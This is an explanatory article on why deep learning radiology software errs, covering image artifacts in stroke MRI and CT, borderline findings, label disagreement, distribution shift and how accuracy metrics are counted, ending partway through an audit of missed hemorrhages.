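# Failures of deep learning in radiology: image artifacts, borderline findings, narrow scope and unfamiliar hospital data

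## How image-reading software reaches a result and how its errors are counted

Radiologists diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body. Their main tools include X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which assembles cross-sections from X-ray measurements at many angles), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and mammography (X-rays of the breast). Over the past decade, much of the software for analyzing these images has come to rely on deep learning, in which a program learns from examples, by adjusting millions of numbers called weights, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals now run such programs on patients' scans to look for brain hemorrhages, lung nodules, fractures and breast cancer, usually with a radiologist reading the same scan.

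Radiologists make errors in an estimated 3 to 5 percent of their readings of diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Knowable Magazine. The software's errors often have different causes.

### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, called pixels. In a chest X-ray, each pixel records how much radiation reached one point of the detector. In a CT slice, it records how strongly the tissue at one point absorbs X-rays. Many programs first shrink the image to a fixed size, which loses detail. Shrinking a CT slice from 512 by 512 pixels to 224 by 224 reduces a bleed four pixels wide to less than two.

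The convolutional neural network is the older of the two common designs. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixel values by the weight that covers it, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right produces a map of vertical edges. The products add up to zero over an even patch of tissue, and to 570 over a vertical border with pixel values of 10 on the left and 200 on the right.

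One layer of the network holds dozens or more of such filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Edges combine into curves and textures, and those into larger shapes. The network also shrinks the maps between layers, so a filter in a late layer covers a large part of the original image. At the end, the network condenses each map to a single number, multiplies these numbers by a last set of weights and adds the products to get a total, z. The formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into the score, s, which lies between 0 and 1.

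A vision transformer, the newer design, first cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The program converts each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. In every layer, it compares each patch with all the others, computes a weight for each pair and updates each patch's list with a weighted average over the whole image. Information from the left and right lungs can therefore combine in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need several layers. Both designs end by computing a weighted sum and converting it to a score. For CT and MRI, which produce stacks of slices, a program either scores each slice separately and merges the results or uses three-dimensional filters.

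### How training sets the weights

A training program sets the network's weights, starting from random values. Developers give it scans labeled 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The network scores a batch of scans, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. A common choice is −log(s) for a diseased scan and −log(1 − s) for a healthy one, where s is the score. A diseased scan adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The program uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many times over the whole collection of scans.

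The loss is calculated only from scores and labels, so it has no term for anatomy. Using any pixel pattern that correlates with the label will lower the loss, even if the pattern is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. The training program also adjusts the weights to fit wrong labels exactly as it does correct ones.

Developers hold back some scans to test whether the weights work on new patients. All of a patient's scans have to go in the same set, either training or test. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, describes work by Yagis and colleagues on brain-scan classifiers whose data were split by individual MRI slice instead. Neighboring slices of one brain look nearly alike, so information leaked from the training set into the test set and the measured performance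 was far too high.

### From a score to a flag

A score such as 0.63 is of little use in a busy reading room, so the software flags a scan if its score is above a threshold. Manufacturers usually set the threshold using test data. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of disease only if the software is well calibrated, that is, if about 80 of every 100 scans with that score turn out to show the disease.

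When a scan's score is close to the threshold, a slight change in the pixels can turn a flag on or off. The grey-zone cases are these scans, scans on which the finding is barely visible, and scans on which experts disagree.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a scan of a patient with disease that the software fails to flag, and a false positive is a scan of a patient without disease that it flags. Four measures describe how often these errors occur.

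Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of the scans that show the disease, and a specificity of 94 percent, meaning that it correctly leaves 94 percent of the other scans unflagged. One hospital runs it on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease, so the prevalence, or share of scans with the disease, is 10 percent. Another hospital runs it on 10,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease, so the prevalence is 1 percent.

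| | Prevalence 10% (1,000 scans) | Prevalence 1% (10,000 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Diseased, not flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged | 54 | 594 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 846 | 9,306 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/144 = 62.5% | 90/684 = about 13% |
| Negative predictive value | 846/856 = 98.8% | 9,306/9,316 = 99.9% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged scans that have the disease. A radiologist would find that most flags are correct at the first hospital and about seven in eight are false alarms at the second, although the program is the same and misses ten patients at each. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged scans that are free of the disease. It looks very good when the disease is rare, but a program that never flagged anything would also reach 99 percent at the second hospital.

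All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three diseased scans score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased scan scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags two of the three diseased scans.

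If a different scanner halves every score, the scans stay in the same order and the AUC stays at 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the software flags nothing. A good AUC at a new hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will flag the right scans there. Moving the threshold sometimes fixes the problem.

Averages can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. Of the 100 diseased scans in the table, 80 might show large hemorrhages and 20 might show small ones. If the software flags 78 of the large hemorrhages and 12 of the small ones, its overall sensitivity is still 90 percent, but its sensitivity for small hemorrhages is 60 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* summarizes work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who call this hidden stratification. It is hardest to notice when the labels do not distinguish the subgroups.

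### Where the right answers come from

Every number in the table depends on knowing which 100 patients are ill. An evaluation's reference standard is the judgement or test result it takes as the truth, and each of the usual standards can be wrong in a different way.

The cheapest source of labels is the archive of radiology reports. A text-processing program can label hundreds of thousands of scans by searching their old reports for disease names. It can misinterpret phrases such as "no sign of pneumonia" or "pneumonia cannot be excluded". The radiologist may also have missed a finding, or left out one that everyone on the ward already knew about. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* concludes that ambiguous or inconsistent labels can lead a model to learn a hospital's habits of documentation and diagnosis instead of stable features of the disease.

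Expert panels produce better labels but are much more expensive. Several radiologists label each scan independently and settle differences by vote or discussion. They still see only the image, and they can all miss the same finding. If the software flags a cancer that the whole panel missed, the evaluation records a false positive.

For cancer, the strongest evidence is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. The needle can miss the tumor, but a bigger problem is that doctors biopsy only people they already suspect of having cancer. If a hospital biopsied only the patients the software flagged, it would never discover the cancers the software missed, and the software's sensitivity would appear to be 100 percent.

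Researchers can identify some of the cancers the software missed by following patients for a year or two and counting any cancer that emerges as a miss. However, some of those tumors will have developed after the scan, so the software could not have found them. Follow-up can also overlook cancers in patients who move away and slow-growing cancers that remain undetected until after the study ends.

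Small errors in the reference standard can substantially distort measured performance. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 scans, suppose the labels wrongly mark 2 percent of the 900 healthy patients, or 18 people, as diseased. With a specificity of 94 percent, the software flags about one of them. The labels now count 118 patients as diseased, and the software flags about 91 of them, so its measured sensitivity drops from 90 percent to 77 percent even though the software hasn't changed.

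### When the data in use differ from the training data

Statisticians describe the scans a program receives with a joint distribution, p(x, y), the probability of encountering an image x together with a disease status y. Training fits the program's weights to one such distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the program is then used on scans from a different one. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), where the bar means "given", and statisticians use these factors to distinguish three kinds of shift.

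Sometimes the distribution of images, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the chance of disease given a particular image, stays the same. A hospital might switch its CT scanners to a sharper reconstruction kernel, the setting that governs how raw measurements become a picture, and the slices become grainier. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that an expert may find such technical differences trivial even though they alter the software's input considerably. The radiologist would make the same diagnosis as before, but the software's filters now add up kinds of pixel values that rarely occurred in training.

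Prevalence, p(y), can change while p(x | y), the appearance of images with and without the disease, stays the same. Developers might train a hemorrhage detector on emergency patients, 10 percent of whom have a hemorrhage, and a clinic might then use it on outpatients, 1 percent of whom do. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPV falls sharply, as it does from the left column of the table to the right.

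The meaning of the label can also change, which changes p(y | x). For example, if the training labels counted every lung nodule of 4 millimeters or more as positive and the hospital's guideline starts at 6 millimeters, the same scan with a 5-millimeter nodule would be positive in the training data and negative at the hospital.

In real hospitals, the prevalence of a disease and its appearance usually change together. Emergency patients probably have larger and more frequent hemorrhages than outpatients, so when software is moved from emergency patients to outpatients, the hemorrhages are both rarer and harder to detect, and sensitivity drops. A systematic review by Yu and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, found that most deep learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis performed worse on outside data than on their developers' own test data. This is roughly what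 one would expect, because a test set from the same hospital shares its scanners, patients and reporting habits with the training set, and so cannot reveal a dependence on any of them.

A shift can also develop after the software is in use, which is called drift. For example, the hospital may replace a scanner, a vendor may update its image processing, or a new clinic may begin to refer a different kind of patient. A program that passed every test on its first day can then perform worse, even though the program itself has not changed.

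### How hospitals use the software

How an error affects a patient depends on where the software is used in the radiology department's workflow. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical software for an intended use, which specifies particular findings, patients and scan types. The agency also examines the product's role alongside the radiologist.

In triage, the most cautious role, the software moves flagged scans toward the top of the radiologist's queue. The FDA defines triage products as ones that prioritize and notify but give no other information from the image. According to the Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), a triage product runs in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for all cases. If the software misses a hemorrhage, a radiologist still reads the scan, though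 perhaps later than they would have without the software, because false alarms have moved ahead of it.

Software used as a second reader produces its own result to compare with the radiologist's. Many European breast-screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram, and software can replace one of them. The benefit depends on the two readers missing different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, describes to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95 percent of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90 percent, and argues that radiologists would still find some of the 5 percent it misses. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss only 0.5 percent of nodules. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a faint nodule is harder for both to detect.

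Decision-support software shows radiologists its score, outline or measurement while they are forming an opinion, so a wrong result can sway them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Knowable Magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when influenced by incorrect AI predictions.

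Finally, the software can issue the result for some scans on its own, typically those it scores as normal. No radiologist looks at these scans, so none can catch a false negative.

The FDA groups this software by technical function more than by these four roles. Its categories are software for diagnosing lesions suspicious of cancer, medical image analyzers, triage software, and software that combines detection with diagnosis. A petition in October 2025 asked the agency to exempt products in these categories, under certain conditions, from review before sale. The agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

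The FDA has now authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled radiology products, by an approximate count. It last updated its official list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, on September 4, 2026, according to the log in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026). The list is not comprehensive, because the agency compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Golshani and Joseph counted 1,094 radiology entries among 1,430 with dates up to December 2025, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from Golshani's company, GigHz. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, adds 135 for the first half of 2026. The sum, 1,229, is an unofficial approximation because it combines counts from two versions of the list.

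Authorization is limited evidence of a device's accuracy in daily use. About 97 percent of AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show substantial equivalence to a product already on sale, according to IntuitionLabs. Sivakumar and colleagues, whose figures appear in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, examined the documents of 717 radiology devices and found that 33 of them (5 percent) had been tested prospectively, on patients as they came in rather than on archived scans. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 devices across all specialties to registered prospective trials. Much of the evidence on how these products fail has therefore come from hospitals and researchers who tested them after authorization.

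The documented failures fall into four kinds. Artifacts are features of the image that come from the scan itself and not from the body, such as blur from a patient's movement. They can hide or imitate a finding. In borderline cases, the evidence in the image is so slight that the software could either flag the scan or not. The software may also fail to flag a disease outside its intended use, even when the disease is plain on the scan, because nobody trained it to detect that disease. And when a hospital's machines or patients differ from those in the training data, a threshold that worked elsewhere can produce quite different numbers of misses and false alarms.

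## Patient movement in stroke MRI

A brain MRI takes several minutes, and the patient has to lie still throughout. People with a suspected stroke often can't, because they are confused, partly paralyzed or unable to follow instructions. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, measured how much patient movement affects a commercial deep learning tool. They ran Cerebriu's Apollo 2.12 on scans from 775 of 800 consecutive adults scanned for suspected stroke at one Danish hospital in the first half of 2020, after excluding the other 25. The reference standard was a single neuroradiologist's reading, which identified ischemic strokes (caused by a blocked artery) in 216 patients, hemorrhages in 12 and tumors or other masses in 20.

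Two radiology residents independently checked the scans for motion artifacts. Both recorded an artifact in 57 scans (7.4 percent), and the team counted only these. The patients in these scans were 78 years old on average, compared with 67 for the rest, and 46 percent had a weak or paralyzed limb, compared with 21 percent of the rest.

### How movement causes blur and ghosts

An MRI scanner uses a radio pulse to excite hydrogen nuclei in the body's water, and a coil records the faint signal they give off. Extra magnetic fields, called gradients, make that signal depend on position, so each measurement gives the strength and alignment of one pattern of light and dark stripes. The scanner stores these measurements in a grid called k-space, and a calculation called the Fourier transform adds up the stripes to produce the image. The center of the grid holds the coarse stripes, which make up the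 smooth areas of the image, and the outer parts hold the fine stripes, which make up the edges.

In the most common scheme, the scanner fills the grid line by line. According to *k-Space tutorial*, neighboring points on a line are recorded microseconds apart, while neighboring lines are recorded one repetition time apart. The repetition time, which is the wait between one excitation and the next, ranges from tens of milliseconds to several seconds. A nod of the head therefore hardly disturbs any single line, but the lines after it are recorded with the head in a different position from the lines before it.

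If the head shifts by a distance d across the lines (the phase-encoding direction), a pattern with k stripes per millimeter moves out of alignment by 360° × k × d. A 2-millimeter shift moves stripes that repeat every 100 millimeters by about 7 degrees, which makes little difference, but it moves stripes that repeat every 4 millimeters by 180 degrees, so light falls where dark should be. The fine stripes from after the movement no longer line up with those from before it, and the edges blur.

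Repeated movement produces ghosts. If the head rocks between position A during the odd lines and position B during the even ones, the recorded data equal the average of the two positions plus or minus half their difference, with the sign flipping from each line to the next. In the Fourier transform, this alternating sign shifts the difference by half the width of the picture, which leaves a slightly blurred head with a faint second copy of its edges half a picture away. Slower rhythms put the copies closer together, and irregular movement scatters them into overlapping bands. Every point of k-space contributes to the whole image, as *Swin Transformer and the Unet Architecture to Correct Motion Artifacts* points out, so a ghost of the scalp can lie across the middle of the brain.

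### Why a ghost can pass for blood

Sequences that show blood are especially vulnerable to patient movement. A sequence is one programmed series of pulses and gradients, and a stroke examination combines several. Many sequences use an extra radio pulse to cancel signal losses from small irregularities in the magnetic field. Blood-sensitive sequences (SWI and T2*) omit that pulse because the iron in blood causes these irregularities. The nuclei around a hemorrhage fall out of step, their signals cancel and the blood appears as a dark patch. This effect needs time to build up before each measurement, which makes the sequence slower and gives the patient more time to move. SWI is also usually acquired in three dimensions, so each measurement contributes to every slice and a single nod can spoil the entire stack.

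Krag and colleagues found motion artifacts on 94 of 823 blood-sensitive sequences (11 percent). They also found them on 6 percent of FLAIR sequences, which suppress the signal from fluid, and 4 percent of diffusion-weighted sequences, which show fresh ischemic strokes and usually record each slice in a fraction of a second. Sequences with artifacts lasted 210 seconds on average, compared with 175 seconds for those without.

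On a blood-sensitive image, a ghost and a hemorrhage can both appear as a small dark band on gray brain tissue. A radiologist can often tell them apart by following the band across the skull into the air outside the head, or by checking the same spot on another sequence. The network can use only the filters it learned in training. Cerebriu trained Apollo on 1,305 scans from five hospitals in Brazil, India, Ukraine and the United States and on 1,763 scans from two research collections. If few of these showed severe movement, a filter that responded to any dark band would have added almost nothing to the training loss, so training would have done little to correct it. Krag and colleagues suggest that the training images may have been mostly of higher quality, but they did not test this explanation.

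### False alarms and misses in the Danish scans

The counts for hemorrhage show which way the errors went.

| | No motion artifact (718 scans) | Motion artifact (57 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a hemorrhage | 9 | 3 |
| Tool: hemorrhages flagged | 9 | 2 |
| Tool: false alarms | 85 of 709 | 18 of 54 |
| Tool: accuracy | 633/718 = 88% | 38/57 = 67% |
| Reports: hemorrhages found | 7 | 1 |
| Reports: false alarms | 0 of 709 | 2 of 54 |
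| Reports: accuracy | 716/718 = 99.7% | 53/57 = 93% |

On scans with motion artifacts, the tool's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points and the accuracy of the hospital's radiology reports fell by 7. Almost all of the tool's drop came from false alarms, as its specificity fell from 88 to 67 percent. Its sensitivity fell from nine out of nine to two out of three because it missed one patient, an 83-year-old man with fluid collections on both sides of the brain that the paper describes as "hygromas/subdural hematomas" (a hygroma contains clear fluid and a subdural hematoma contains blood). The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether movement hides hemorrhages. Only 3 of the 775 patients had both a hemorrhage and motion artifacts, and at that rate, collecting 100 such cases would require about 26,000 patients.

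The reports' measured accuracy is somewhat inflated because the neuroradiologist who set the reference standard could read the reports first. Even so, the reports missed 4 of the 12 hemorrhages, while the tool missed 1. The tool also raised 103 false alarms alongside its 11 correct flags, giving it a positive predictive value of just under 10 percent.

Most of those false alarms had nothing to do with movement. The tool made 104 errors about hemorrhage in 775 scans, a rate of 13.4 percent, and 85 errors in the 718 scans without artifacts, a rate of 11.8 percent. The attributable fraction is the share of errors that would disappear if the lower rate applied to everyone:

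(13.4 − 11.8) / 13.4 ≈ 12 percent

In whole scans, the model made 19 errors among the 57 patients who moved. At the error rate for patients who did not move, it would have made about 7, so movement accounts for about 12 of the 104 errors. Krag and colleagues put the share of errors due to movement at 3 percent for ischemic strokes and 2 percent for tumors, where accuracy did not fall significantly.

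Even the 12 percent figure depends on movement being the only relevant difference between the groups. The patients who moved were eleven years older, and older brains contain more calcium deposits and traces of old bleeding, which also look dark on blood-sensitive images. Many of these patients were also above 75, the upper age limit for the tool's intended use. Krag and colleagues compared accuracy without adjusting for age, so some of the 18 false alarms may be due to age.

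The count of 57 scans with motion artifacts is uncertain because the two residents agreed only modestly about which scans had them. Both recorded an artifact on 57 scans and at least one did on 191, so they agreed on 641 of 775 scans, or 83 percent. Two people who each marked 16 percent of scans at random would agree on 73 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was (83 − 73)/(100 − 73), or about 0.36. Counting every scan on which either resident saw an artifact raises the attributable fraction to 21 percent. Under either definition, motion does not explain most of the false alarms.

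Krag and colleagues excluded 25 patients because their scans lacked a necessary sequence, the tool could not process them, or every sequence was too poor for the neuroradiologist to judge. The last group must have included some of the patients who moved most. Excluding them was the only sensible choice, since nobody could say what an unreadable scan should have shown, but it means the results describe patients who moved moderately. Krag and colleagues note that accuracy studies usually exclude severe artifacts, and they found no earlier work to compare with theirs.

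### Metal and movement on CT

Studies of CT software seem at first to contradict the Danish result. Movement is less of a problem in CT because it is much faster than MRI, but metal and thick bone cause an artifact called beam hardening. An X-ray beam contains a range of energies, and dense material absorbs the low ones first. The reconstruction program calculates the image as if the mixture of energies stayed the same, which produces light and dark streaks. Fresh blood is bright on CT, so a light streak across the brain can resemble it.

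In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023), Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues tested a hemorrhage detector built into a Siemens scanner on 432 emergency head CTs in Erlangen, Germany. It caught 51 of 52 hemorrhages and raised 39 false alarms. Motion artifacts were present in 18 percent of the false alarms and 16 percent of the correct flags, and pronounced beam hardening was present in 10 and 8 percent, respectively. Excluding all of these scans raised the positive predictive value only from 56.7 to 58.2 percent, and they concluded that artifacts did not explain the low value.

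That conclusion is fair for positive predictive value, but specificity can fall without changing that value. In the Danish data, scans with motion artifacts made up 17 percent of Apollo's false alarms and 18 percent of its correct flags, so excluding them would have barely changed the positive predictive value. Yet specificity was 21 points lower on those scans. The patients who moved were also more likely to be bleeding (3 of 57, against 9 of 718), which offset the effect of the lower specificity on the positive predictive value. A comparison of flagged scans alone, like the one in Erlangen, cannot rule out a similar fall in specificity.

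*Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a study in Sydney, avoids this problem because a neuroradiologist graded the artifacts on all 527 scans, whether or not the software had flagged them. On the 111 scans with metal artifacts, mostly from dental fillings, earrings and ear implants, sensitivity was 91 percent and specificity 98 percent, about the same as overall. The developers had removed scans with severe metal or motion artifacts from the training data, so a network can cope with some artifacts that were rare or absent in its training. However, there were only 22 severe cases, 18 from metal and 4 from movement or other problems during the scan. The published counts imply that the software raised no false alarms on the 72 hemorrhage-free scans with mild or moderate metal artifacts and two on the 17 with severe ones. These numbers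 are too small to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the average accuracy holds for the worst scans.

Two later evaluations of AI on CT sorted false alarms by cause. Beam hardening caused 9 of 46 in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, and artifacts caused 16 of 101 in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. Calcium deposits, tumors and thickened membranes around the brain caused more false alarms than artifacts did. Artifacts seem to cause a noticeable minority of false alarms on both CT and MRI, perhaps a fifth at most.

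### Altering images on purpose

Comparing patients who moved with patients who lay still always confuses the effects of movement with those of age and illness. Researchers can avoid this by degrading an image themselves and running the software on both the original and the degraded version, so that the patient and the correct answer stay the same.

Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts*, scanned 110 volunteers at rest and again while they nodded 5 or 10 times. Three deep learning programs that outline brain regions gave more consistent results across good and bad images than FreeSurfer, an older program that does not use deep learning. Neural networks are therefore not always more sensitive to movement than older methods. However, this result may not apply to deciding whether a small dark spot is blood, which is a different task from outlining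 a large structure whose position is roughly known.

Other tests alter the stored image. At the University of Maryland, researchers rotated hand X-rays and ran them through an award-winning program that estimates the age of a child's bones. Its average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months when the hand was upside down, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). A radiologist would turn the image back. Changes in brightness, contrast and resolution also made the program less accurate, but adding the usual left or right marker did not. The researcher who presented the study acknowledged that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated images are not uncommon in practice.

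A network's sensitivity to noise can depend on how software prepares the image. In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* (2023), the same added noise reduced the AUC to 0.80 with one preparation method and to 0.50, no better than chance, with another.

*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network on dozens of altered versions of 640 X-rays of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Blurring reduced accuracy most, as one would expect when the sign of a fracture is a thin line. Increasing local contrast, which makes edges easier for a human reader to see, made the network miss more fractures.

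### Disease that an artifact hides

Lin and colleagues' result is one of the few recent demonstrations that a degraded image can make software miss disease. In the clearest, *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* (2025), Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues put 32 artificial lung nodules in a plastic model of a chest and scanned it three times at each of six radiation settings. When the images were reconstructed with filtered back projection, a standard method, a commercial program detected 74 percent of the nodules at the highest dose. At the lowest, about a seventieth of that dose, the images were so noisy that the program detected none, not even solid nodules 12 millimeters across. Two radiologists could still see 62.5 percent, although they knew where the nodules were.

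The program searches only inside the area that it has identified as lung. In one example from Tsuchiya and colleagues, the noise was so strong that the program could not find the lung at all, so it had no area to search. Reconstructing the same raw data with a deep learning method that suppresses noise brought nodule detection back to 66 percent.

Evidence from patients is more limited. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of stroke software for CT, reports a sensitivity of 65 percent on scans with artifacts and 59 percent on scans without. Only 17 of the stroke patients had scans with artifacts, and the paper warns against taking the result as proof that artifacts are harmless.

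Studies of human readers suggest that some kinds of artifact reduce cancer detection much more than others. Gas in the rectum distorts MRI scans of the prostate, but *Prostate MRI cancer detection rate by deep learning-assisted image quality categorization* (Nakai, Froemming and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same cancer detection rate in 141 examinations with severe gas artifacts (24 percent) as in 705 matched ones without (26 percent). The paper also cites an earlier study in which moderate to severe artifacts from metal hip implants were associated with a 74 percent lower detection rate. No comparably large study has measured how different artifacts separately affect what software misses.

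### Repeating, correcting or withholding

The oldest response to patient movement is to repeat the scan. *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography*, a European consensus statement on CT of the lung arteries, advises repeating any examination too poor for a diagnosis. Radiographers in the Danish hospital had repeated at least one sequence in 96 of the 775 patients. Apollo's accuracy for hemorrhage was 82 percent in these patients and 87 percent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A better second image may help little because Apollo analyzes every suitable sequence it receives and labels the whole scan positive if it finds something on any of them. A false alarm on the spoiled images therefore remains unless someone keeps those images away from the software.

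An information leaflet is an inexpensive way to reduce patient movement. Krag and colleagues cite a trial in which 9 percent of patients who received a leaflet before their scan had motion artifacts, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. Leaflets will probably help less with patients who have just had a stroke.

Motion correction changes how the scanner collects or processes the data. Swapping the phase-encoding direction sends the ghosts along another axis, away from the organ of interest. Radial sampling records lines through the center of k-space like the spokes of a wheel, so it measures the coarse stripes repeatedly and averages out their errors. *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a 2026 guide from a European working group, illustrates both techniques with clearly better images from a patient. Better-looking images are weaker evidence of benefit than fewer wrong diagnoses.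 Methods that remove noise also do not necessarily remove ghosts. In *Deep learning reconstruction in biparametric prostate MRI*, six readers rated motion artifacts as worse on one type of image after deep learning reconstruction, although noise had improved.

The third option is a program that checks image quality first and withholds the result if the scan is too poor. Krag and colleagues recommend this, and their counts allow a rough estimate of its value. A perfect check that rejected exactly the 57 scans would have removed 18 of the 103 false alarms and 2 of the 11 correct flags. Specificity would have risen from 86.5 to 88 percent, but nine in ten of the remaining flags would still have been wrong. A stricter check that rejected every scan on which either resident saw movement would have withheld a quarter of all results.

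Krag and colleagues found no program that could assess motion on the MRI sequences used for stroke. The programs they found were for a different type of brain image, which their hospital's stroke protocol does not include. Developers would also need labels to train a program for stroke sequences, and it is unclear whose labels they should use when agreement between raters has a kappa of only 0.36. Mammography has a similar problem. *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography*, a 2026 evaluation, found low agreement between software and human readers on which images were inadequate, the only category that would trigger a repeat.

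Users also have to be able to tell a withheld result from a negative one. On the noisiest images of the plastic chest, the nodule program made almost no marks, correct or incorrect, so a user would have seen much the same screen as for a healthy lung.

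## Small hemorrhages and faint nodules at the limit of visibility

A scan without artifacts can still be ambiguous when the only sign of disease is a millimeter of blood or a nodule half hidden behind a rib. On many of these borderline scans, the finding is barely visible, experts disagree about it, and the software's score is near the threshold. But each can occur without the others. Two radiologists may disagree about an obvious shadow because one thinks it is a scar and the other thinks it is a tumor, and software may give a score near zero to a faint hemorrhage that every expert agrees is there.

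### How disagreement among experts becomes a score

Suppose the training data contain many scans with the same faint bright line along a fold of the brain, so alike that the network cannot tell them apart. Radiologists labeled 6 in 10 of these scans as hemorrhage and 4 in 10 as normal. The network has to give them all the same score, s, and the average loss (this formula is called cross-entropy) is

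L(s) = −0.6 log(s) − 0.4 log(1 − s)

The slope of this curve, −0.6/s + 0.4/(1 − s), is zero at s = 0.6, where the average loss is 0.67. The average loss for a score of 0.9 is 0.98, so training moves the network away from a confident answer. If the manufacturer sets the threshold at 0.7, the software flags none of these scans and misses every real hemorrhage among them. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, including any that are normal.

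Developers often collect several labels for each scan and keep only the majority label. If each of five radiologists independently has a 60 percent chance of calling a faint line blood, the majority will call it blood 68 percent of the time, and the best score rises from 0.60 to 0.68. For a fainter line with a 40 percent chance, the best score falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Software trained on majority labels therefore looks more certain than the radiologists were. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of votes, which estimates the true probability better than any single vote does. This preserves the radiologists' doubt but doesn't resolve it, and a common calibration test penalizes models that reflect that doubt. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example from language processing in which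 people split 62, 25 and 13 percent among three answers. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.62 counts as underconfident because the test compares it only with the majority's choice.

Disagreement of this kind is common in radiology. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines 500 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection that five radiologists had labeled independently. All five saw atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) on 32 of the X-rays, and all five ruled it out on 200. They disagreed on the other 268.

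### Sixteen missed hemorrhages in a British audit

Radiologists at the British company Medica read urgent scans remotely for hospitals. Since late 2020, Medica has run qER, a hemorrhage detector from the Indian company Qure.ai, on head CTs. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of 1,315 of these scans, each from a different patient, from 44 hospitals between September 2023 and January 2024. Each scan was audited by one of 30 experienced radiologists. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Qure.ai.

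| | Auditor saw hemorrhage | Auditor saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| Software did not flag | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The software missed 16 of 112 hemorrhages (14.3 percent). Of the 165 scans it flagged, 96 showed a hemorrhage, a positive predictive value of 58.2 percent. Of the 1,150 it left unflagged, 1,134 did not, a negative predictive value of 98.6 percent. A program that never flagged anything would have had a negative predictive value of 91.5 percent (1,203/1,315). About 1 in 12 of all scans showed a hemorrhage, compared with about 1 in 72 of those the software left unflagged.

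Nine of the 16 missed hemorrhages were subarachnoid (in the thin fluid-filled space around the brain), and the auditors described eight of those nine as small or tiny. Four others were subdural (under the brain's outer membrane), and three were inside the brain tissue. The auditors reported none of the 16 as significant.

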